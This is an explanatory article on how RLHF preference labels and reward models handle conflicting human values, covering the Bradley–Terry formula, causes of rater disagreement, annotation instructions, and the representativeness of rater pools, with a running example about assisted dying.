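# Specifying preference labels and reward models where people's values conflict

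## How preference labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and each preference label records which response a rater judged better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers then train the language model further so that its responses receive higher scores from the reward model.

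On many prompts, raters want roughly the same thing. Few would prefer an article summary that invents a quotation over one that doesn't. Raters disagree more on moral and political questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. Response A argues for legalisation, response B gives the case for and against, and response C declines to answer. People who have thought hard about the issue will rank these responses differently, but the reward model has to produce a single ranking.

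### From a choice to a score

A rater sees the prompt with two of the responses, A and B, and picks B. The label stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. In the plain form of the method, the label leaves out the rater's reasons and identity.

The reward model is usually a language model whose developers have removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. To fit that number to the labels they need a formula linking scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard framework:

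P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, B) is the score of B as a response to x, and r(x, A) is the score of A. The sigmoid function σ turns any number d into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.4, the gap d is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted probability that a rater picks B is 1/1.45, or 69%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

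Fitting means choosing scores that make the observed labels probable. For each label the developers compute a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the response the rater chose, y⁻ is the other response, and log is the natural logarithm. With the scores above, a rater who picks B adds 0.37 to the total loss, and a rater who picks A adds 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all labels. Each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger the further the prediction was from the rater's choice.

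Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose B over A. If the reward model can set the two scores freely, the loss is smallest when the formula gives B a 60% chance of being chosen. This happens when B's score is higher than A's by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap between the scores reflects the 60/40 split but contains no other information about the raters.

### Training against the score

In the last step the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training raises is the score minus a penalty:

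r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the responses of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers add the penalty because they fitted the reward model to text much like the starting model's, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, note that training on a score for cheerful text without such a limit would lead to incoherent writing.

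The value of β also affects how often the trained model gives the answer a minority prefers. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and training reaches the best possible balance of score and penalty. The odds of B over A are then e^(gap/β). With the gap of 0.41 and β at 1, the model gives B 60% of the time and A 40%, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.2, the odds rise to 7.6 to 1 and B appears 88% of the time. This calculation is idealised, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) draws the same general conclusion that a small gap in scores can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

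*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a variant that trains the language model directly on the same labels. The variant scores a response with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and uses this score in the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a separate reward model's output. Conflicting labels pose the same problem for this variant because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it provides no theory of whose preferences count.

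### Where the method came from

RLHF in its present form began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. The researchers likened their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however clear the choice is. The method therefore allowed for raters' mistakes but not for differences in what raters want, though this was hardly needed for tasks like the backflip.

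Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, and agreement fell. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four passages, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries. They attributed the disagreement to the lack of an unambiguous right answer to such questions, even for people who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent.

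The version that shaped later chatbots is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to them. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, even when InstructGPT had a hundredth of the parameters. Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data could seldom show where a second person would have chosen differently.

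Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labels reflected the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions. To test whether the scores carried over to other people, they fitted reward models to the choices of four-fifths of the labelers. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were fitted to. The drop is small, but the team had hired the labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers on a trial task, so the result is weak evidence about people with other values.

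### Four causes of disagreement

Why did 40 of the 100 raters choose A? The reason matters, because each possible one calls for a different response from the developer.

Some raters may have made a mistake. A tired rater skims B, misses the second half, and takes it for a one-sided essay. Others may have understood the question differently because its wording was ambiguous. Told to pick the more "helpful" response, one rater looks for information and picks B, while another thinks a helpful assistant answers what it was asked, and picks A.

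Missing context is a separate problem that better instructions would not fix. A rater can't tell from the prompt whether the user is a student preparing for a debate or a person with a terminal illness, and a rater who imagines the patient may judge all three responses differently. The InstructGPT contractors likewise could not see where a response would appear or who would read it.

Value conflict is the disagreement that would remain if everyone had the same facts, understood the question in the same way and made no mistakes. For example, one rater picks A because they believe a competent adult may decide when to die. Another picks B because they believe the law must never permit a doctor to end a life, and they see A as arguing for something wrong. A preference for bullet points over paragraphs also fits this definition, though such differences matter little.

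This division adapts the one that Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew from 132 publications and ten interviews with people who had worked on labelling projects. For mistakes, they suggest retraining or filtering raters; for ambiguity, better instructions; and for items that lack information, reprocessing the data or dropping the item. As an example of misdiagnosis, they cite a 2025 study of managers who took widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the task was more likely unclear or impossible. For disagreement that depends on personal values, they again suggest better instructions. On assisted dying, an instruction such as "prefer responses that take no side" will raise agreement, but only because the choice between A and B is then made before the rater has read either.

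In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and found prompts open to several readings, differences of taste, unnoticed errors, and disagreements about refusals. For example, a rater may dislike response C because its refusal looks like a malfunction, or because the rater believes an assistant owes people an answer.

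A rater may also have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found one person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. The second kind was the most common on value-laden material. The sample contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Still, these cases mean that a split over assisted dying is not necessarily a value conflict. Asking the same raters again some weeks later would help show whether it is, but few studies do this. Harvey and colleagues report a count of 56 papers that did, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

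### Why the formula counts all of it as noise

One common derivation of the Bradley–Terry model starts from individual people. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) presents it, rater i has a private value uᵢ(x, y) for each response, a random disturbance is added to each value, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances have a particular bell-like distribution, the sigmoid formula holds exactly for that rater. Developers then pool everyone's labels and fit a single r(x, y), without the subscript i. The formula now attributes any difference between two people's choices to the random disturbance, whether the real reason was a slip, a vague question, an unknown user or a moral conviction.

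The 60–40 split could come from 100 people who all slightly favour B and waver, or from 60 firm opponents of A and 40 firm supporters. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases. More labels of the same kind would not distinguish between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

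These problems do little harm where people share a standard. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a plain difference in quality, and there the errors tend to cancel, but they cancel less well on contested material. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unclear whether such filtering produces a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related effect in training, where reward models given pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

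Forcing raters to choose one response also loses information. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues read this as evidence of several valid viewpoints, such as dating the country's independence to 1957 or to 1963. The 79% figure alone doesn't support that reading, because participants accepted the response in 625 of 963 judgments, and accepting at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better support. The count does show that people will often accept more than one response when the form allows it. A rater who has to pick one cannot record that both B and C are acceptable.

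### Choices that decide which response wins

A specification choice is any decision that fixes what the reward measures. For the question about assisted dying, the main ones are these:

- The wording of the rater's question. "Which response is more useful?" and "Which is less likely to upset someone?" could well have different winners, and the second helps C.
- The raters. Hospice doctors, disability-rights campaigners and students on a crowdwork site may not choose alike.
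- The criteria. A written rule against taking sides removes A from contention, and a rule that rewards direct answers removes C.
- The responses on offer. None of the three argues against legalisation, so an opponent can only pick the least bad, and no label can reward that opponent's own view.
- The pooling rule. A could have the most first choices while B beats both A and C in direct comparisons; Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry fitting, in an idealised setting, ranks responses by an old voting score, the Borda count.
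- The models: the one that developers turn into a reward model, and any AI judge, a language model that does the comparing in place of people.

Someone has to make these choices, and a developer who keeps the defaults is also choosing. People disagree about who has the authority to choose, and some choices will disappoint people without wronging them. Imposition is the narrower case of using one group's values to settle a contested question for people who reject those values and had no fair say.

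## What raters are asked to judge

A preference label is a rater's answer to a question, so its meaning depends on the question. In the earlier assisted dying example, response A argues for legalisation, B gives the case for and against, and C declines to answer. Two raters judge these responses, one who supports legalisation and one who opposes it.

Asked "Which do you prefer?", the supporter probably picks A. The opponent picks B or C, since none of the three argues the opponent's side. But a rater might enjoy reading A and still not want a chatbot to send it to millions of people, and "prefer" doesn't specify which of these judgements to give.

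To answer "Which is more helpful?", both raters have to decide what counts as help. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. A rater who looks for emotional support may find B cold, however informative it is. The two raters could agree on this question, or disagree for reasons unrelated to their views on assisted dying.

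Now suppose the raters are asked which response follows this policy: "On contested moral questions, set out the main positions and endorse none." Both pick B, because A endorses a position and C sets out none. They still disagree about assisted dying, and either may think the policy is cowardly.

In all three cases the reward model receives a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If a developer pools labels from the three questions, the resulting score mixes raters' personal convictions, usefulness and compliance with a rule, and the developer can't separate them afterwards.

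### Surveying raters or instructing them

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of setting a subjective annotation task. In survey-style annotation, raters give their own views, and the labels show what different people believe. In rule-based annotation, raters apply one view that the developer has written into guidelines. Those labels can train a system to apply that view consistently, as a social media company needs for its content policy. Neither is better in general. Röttger and colleagues complained that most dataset creators had chosen neither, so their labels were no use as a survey and didn't encode a consistent rule.

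The names "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for the two methods can mislead, because researchers use "descriptive" in different senses. Under the descriptive method, a label may be a moral judgement, such as one person's feeling that a post is hateful. Other researchers use "descriptive" for factual labels, which record only whether some feature is present. "Does response A take a side?" is a request for a factual label, while "Do you feel that A is biased?" belongs to survey-style annotation.

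To compare the two methods, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The personal-opinion group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what others might think. The guideline group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed criteria, and was told to disregard their own feelings. The short-definition group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a brief definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

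Average agreement was 73.9% in the personal-opinion group, 93.7% in the guideline group and 72.5% in the short-definition group. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The short definition therefore did not measurably improve agreement. Röttger and colleagues concluded that people with so little instruction fall back on their own views, which should worry a developer who gives raters only a sentence on what "harmless" means. Disagreement on ordinary posts would probably be lower, because the researchers chose only posts that had split three earlier raters two to one.

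The κ of 0.78 is good evidence that the guideline group applied the rule, but not that they believed in it. Both groups were random samples of the same pool, so private opinions in the guideline group were probably about as divided as those in the personal-opinion group. The researchers could have tested this directly by also asking the guideline group for their own views, but they did not. A developer who reports 94% agreement on a rule about political neutrality has shown that raters can follow the rule, but agreement could be just as high on a rule that most of them thought unjust.

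Written rules have an advantage even for people who reject them because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, anyone can read published guidelines and object to the belief they contain. It is harder to object to a belief that emerged from several dozen raters' unstated habits.

Raters can also give the same label while interpreting the rules differently. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two people read 200 news sentences and pick which of 12 guidelines applied to each. The pair did not know which guidelines led to the label "subjective" and which to "objective". They chose different guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of these the final label was the same. Another pair, who assigned labels in the usual way, said they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the work went on. The study involved only four people and a fairly dry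 task. Still, a reward model trained only on the labels has no information about which rule produced them, and this will matter when it scores a response on which the rules conflict.

### Why a developer should listen to a rater

The same answer can carry different weight depending on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the population, to decide how the system behaves.

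The wording of a question often implies one of these roles. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are acting as an extension of the company. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" comes closer to asking for a decision. "Which is more helpful?" fits any of the three roles.

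The raters' role determines which quality checks make sense. If raters stand in for the developers, the developers can check the raters' answers against their own and overrule them freely. Agreement between raters is also a fair check when they are reporting a fact. But if raters represent a population whose members disagree, a high agreement score may only mean that the sample is too narrow. Coyne adds that nobody gains authority just by being hired as a rater. That authority would require a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

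The term "preference data" covers judgments that raters made under quite different instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters followed written guidelines, and the researchers collected three to five labels per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the researchers told about 3,600 people in five countries to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Discarding the labels that disagree most is sensible quality control when all raters apply the same guidelines, but in the five-country dataset it would remove some of the differences the researchers set out to collect.

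### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Survey-style annotation also assumes that raters have a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF relies on this assumption even though 60 years of research on surveys and decisions gives reason to doubt it. They place answers on a scale by how much each reveals about a person's values.

Genuine preferences are at one end of the spectrum. A person who holds one tends to give the same answer weeks later and when the question is worded differently. The answer also fits their related opinions and helps predict what they do.

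Other preferences fall in the middle. People construct these during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar case in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses rated by people from many countries. Someone had asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and the chatbot replied that it had no strong opinion. The same person scored this reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. Like responses B and C, the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

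People sometimes give answers with no preference behind them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers attributed this to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding an "I don't know" option changed the results considerably.

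Ghafouri and colleagues treat faults in the question as a separate problem. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable answers, but to a question the developer didn't mean to ask. Repeating the question cannot reveal this, so the developer has to interview raters or compare statistically how different groups use the term.

They would discard answers that don't reflect a real view and ask more carefully where people are forming a view as they answer. Only the genuine preferences that remain need methods that represent conflicting values.

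In one test, the researchers took three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing, and compared the harm scores each person gave to the two requests in a pair. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help. The researchers attribute such gaps to wording. But nobody in that dataset scored an identical request twice, so the test cannot separate the effect of wording from the inconsistency that would occur even if the wording stayed the same.

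A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) held the wording fixed. People compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Because the participants had written the queries themselves, having to guess what the user wanted does not explain the changes.

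A defender of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that it already allows for wavering, since it represents someone who picks B over A 75% of the time as having a weak preference for B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the person is weighing good reasons on both sides. But they object that a 75% rate could also come from the order of the responses or a stray word in the instructions, and a model fitted to such answers will learn to reward the wrong thing. They argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data that developers use.

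For a question about assisted dying, the label records how the rater thinks a chatbot should answer a stranger who asks it, not whether the rater thinks the law should allow assisted dying. Many people have firm views on the law, but fewer have ever considered how a chatbot should answer.

### Two acceptable responses, one winner

Two raters with clear but different views can give the same label when they are forced to choose. One finds B and C equally acceptable and picks B because it reads better, while the other picks B because they consider C's refusal disgraceful. The size of the fitted scores can't show this difference either. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes acceptable.

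The answer options raters are given can have a large effect on the reward. Suppose 80 of 100 raters accept both B and C, and the other 20 accept only B. If the 80 must choose, and all pick B for its slightly better prose, B wins 100 to 0, and the reward model fits the votes better the wider it makes the gap between the two scores, without limit. If the form has a "both acceptable" option, and the developer counts each such answer as half a vote for each response, B wins 60 to 40 and the best-fitting gap is 0.41.

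The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, in which participants accepted or rejected each response separately, gives some idea of how often this might happen. Participants judged sets of three responses 321 times and accepted more than one response 225 times (70%). They accepted all three 85 times and none 6 times. The objection to the study's 79% figure applies less here, because this count only records what individuals marked as acceptable.

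Some of the written reasons contain information that picking a single winner would leave out. For a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and one reason given was that it offered realistic options.

Chua and colleagues then kept only the response accepted most often for each prompt. The first-listed response won 57 prompts and the second-listed won 36, although the second had more acceptances overall, 220 to 212. They present this as a distortion caused by picking single winners. Part of the gap may come from the tie-breaking rule, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no outright winner. The study also had no forced-choice group for comparison, and its instructions told participants there was no single correct answer, which may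 have made them more accepting. The study shows that a forced choice would have discarded information, but it doesn't show which responses people would have chosen.

Offering raters more options on the form can help, but only if the developer uses the answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends finer-grained labels, partly so that researchers can study ties in which people have no preference. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", they did so in 148 of 821 usable judgments, but the researchers fitted their model to the 291 clearest preferences and left the ties out. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters could mark "Neither response is valid", and the researchers removed every comparison on which anyone did.

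### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Even a stable and carefully recorded preference is not the same as a value. A rater may prefer one response because it is shorter, or because they believe a chatbot should leave moral decisions to the user. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) audited 94 papers to find out how researchers handle the difference.

The researchers started from four highly cited papers: the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF in its present form, the InstructGPT paper, and two on training helpful and harmless assistants. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, ranked them by citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the researchers read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value, whether it treats values as principles or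 as preferences that people reveal through choices, and whether it treats values as measurable, meaning that researchers can record them as data with negligible loss of precision. They could also answer "not applicable".

By this count, 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% used principles. The researchers classed 90% of the papers as treating values as measurable. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 91% did not identify whose values they referred to.

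The choice of starting papers probably raised the 82% figure. Those four papers helped establish training on preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too, and work from other traditions was less likely to be sampled. Ranking by citations favours older papers, and the sample ends in 2024, so the audit cannot show whether practice has changed since.

The readings are also open to dispute. The readers agreed 86% of the time on the question about preferences and 89% on measurability, but Krippendorff's α, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, was only 0.37 for preferences and 0.27 for measurability. Lopsided answers can lower α even when raw agreement is high, but Smart and colleagues admit that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three options. They were labelling a contested concept on a short form, and had some of the same trouble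 as the raters whose labels train reward models.

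## Who the raters are and how their answers are recorded

After choosing a question, a developer must decide whom to ask and what form the answers should take. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both and measured how the trained models changed.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender. The prompts came from collections that researchers use to test for harmful or biased answers, and one is a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

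Participants rated individual responses rather than choosing between two. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to say whether a response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, or helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings. A single preference label would merge these judgements, which often conflict. Of the responses that participants found emotionally aware, they also found about a fifth toxic.

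### Training on one group's ratings

According to the study's abstract, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated it 27.9% higher than liberals did. In the detailed results, however, the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%, and 27.9% is their figure for sensitivity.

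These percentages are differences in odds, so they are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, her odds are 1, a comparable man's are 0.82, and his chance of agreeing is 45%. If a liberal has a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, a comparable conservative has a 56% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance, a comparable Black participant has a 59% chance. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with one another, and Krippendorff's α for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

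The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models on each group's ratings, using Direct Preference Optimization and equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

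Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements. But conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps these participants were more lenient, so their ratings trained the models to a lower standard. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini applies a standard closer to that of liberal and White participants. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but nobody asked conservative or Black raters to judge the trained models. They might well have preferred the models trained on their own groups' ratings.

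### How much of each answer to keep

The researchers also trained models on several versions of the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version lowered the toxicity score, compared with the same models before training.

| Version of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | 0.198 |
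| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information that is lost in majority voting.

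The result for averages complicates this conclusion. Averaging hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 give the same 3 as two neutral ratings, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because of ties rather than because it hides disagreement. With about three raters per response and five possible answers, there must often have been no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This would explain why voting barely beat taking one rater's answer. The unanimous version also had much less data. It kept only about 15% of the responses, because raters gave differing answers on the rest (counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different). The researchers report matching the amount of data when they compared groups, but not for this comparison.

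The 22% figure has a similar limit, because no participant answered on a two-point scale. The researchers converted the five-point answers afterwards and dropped the neutral ones. The comparison therefore shows the harm from discarding detail that a developer already has. People asked a yes-or-no question from the start may answer differently.

The study also doesn't show that a larger fall in toxicity is better by every group's standard. GPT-4o-mini's instructions defined toxic language as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially towards cultural, racial or gender groups. Much of the original material was abuse that most people in any of the groups would probably object to, so they may all welcome some of the reduction. But one reader will find a blunt answer about the roles of men and women disrespectful, and another will find it candid. The researchers also did not measure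 whether the trained models' answers were still helpful, and a model can get a low toxicity score by refusing to answer. There was a trade-off even between the two qualities they did measure. When they trained models on emotional awareness and toxicity together, the fall in toxicity shrank from 0.243 to 0.159, a bigger change than any that came from the choice of scale.

### Datasets that record who disagreed

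Three public datasets record more than which response won.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each profile includes demographic details, a description of the person's values in their own words, and their views on how a language model should behave. Participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones such as abortion, and rated each response with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. A researcher can therefore see when someone liked two responses almost equally, which a forced choice would hide. But two people who like a response equally may give it different scores. And because participants wrote their own prompts, people from different groups seldom rated the same responses, so a difference in ratings between groups may come from what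 they talked about. Kirk and colleagues found that differences between individuals persisted within small clusters of near-identical prompts. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, but fourteen people are too few to conclude much about how ratings differ by religion.

In DICES, many people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes storing their votes as distributions across ethnic, age and gender groups, so that researchers can try different ways of combining them. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). With this many votes per conversation, researchers can distinguish disagreement between two groups from disagreement within each. But they can't tell from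 the safety ratings which other response a rater would have preferred, or why one age group rated differently from another.

Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, and 44% of the judgements come with a written reason, which can help to separate a dislike of the tone from a moral objection. The researchers also changed how they produced the responses. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but raters can't express the first preference if every reply is secular. In a test on 60 everyday prompts, sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four responses that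 "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, but the range of values still depends on the model, so some views may be left out.

### Representative of whom?

If a narrow pool of raters distorts the reward, the developer can recruit a representative sample, but must first choose which population it should represent. The share of people who support assisted dying, for example, probably differs among adults in the United States, the chatbot's users and everyone its answers might affect.

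Coyne argues that the right sample depends on the developer's purpose. If raters stand in for the developers, they don't need to resemble the public. If their answers are evidence of what a community believes, the sample should match the community's proportions. Coyne thinks diversity matters more than proportion when the aim is to find out what harms people, because some harms are visible mainly to those who suffer them. A proportional sample of 100 people might include one or two wheelchair users, too few to learn how disabled people hear an argument for assisted dying. A representative group matters most where raters have the authority to decide. But Coyne warns of developers who advertise such authority while keeping most of the control, which makes responsibility for harmful outputs appear to shift to the raters.

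A developer can match a sample only on characteristics that someone has recorded. PRISM's British and American samples match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For questions about assisted dying, religion probably matters more than any of these. Matching on more characteristics can still leave gaps if each quota applies separately, since a panel may have the right share of women and the right share of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65.

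Demographic groups are also a poor guide to what individuals think. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding raters' demographic details to a model that predicts each person's toxicity labels did not significantly improve the predictions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people picked the preferable action in each scenario, and their choices were similar across all the recorded groups, though most lived in the United States or Britain. For Community Alignment, researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in values within every country.

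Pooling creates a further problem for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of both the population and the sample. If three randomly chosen people judge each prompt, 86% of prompts will have no rater from the group, and with ten people per prompt, 60% will have none. Now suppose 1,000 people compare responses B and C. All 50 members of the group prefer C, and the other 950 people prefer B by 60 to 40. B still wins, with 57% of the votes. The group's votes narrow the best-fitting gap between the scores from 0.41 to 0.28, but the reward model ranks B first for everyone, including the group. A developer could recruit more members of the group or give their labels extra weight, but would have to justify how much, and the sample would no longer be proportional.

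Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated letting groups of PRISM participants choose a language model for everyone. In the American sample, groups of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the whole population better, but non-White people worse, than the models chosen by groups of 100 representative people. Whichever model a group chose, many people would have preferred another, because even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the opening exchanges in which it appeared.

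### Removing an avoidable skew

These objections show that a representative sample doesn't settle a value conflict, but they don't justify keeping a skewed one. Suppose 55% of the public prefer B to A, but a developer's young, online raters prefer A by 60 to 40. Training will then reward A, even though most people prefer B. A representative sample would have prevented this without anyone having to resolve the moral question.

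The makeup of the rater pool matters even though demographics predict individuals badly. The gap that Ali and colleagues found between men's and women's toxicity ratings is almost useless for guessing what one man thinks, but an all-male pool would shift every such label in the same direction. In Kirk and colleagues' simulation, all-male groups chose models that suited the American population less well than those chosen by groups drawn from everyone.

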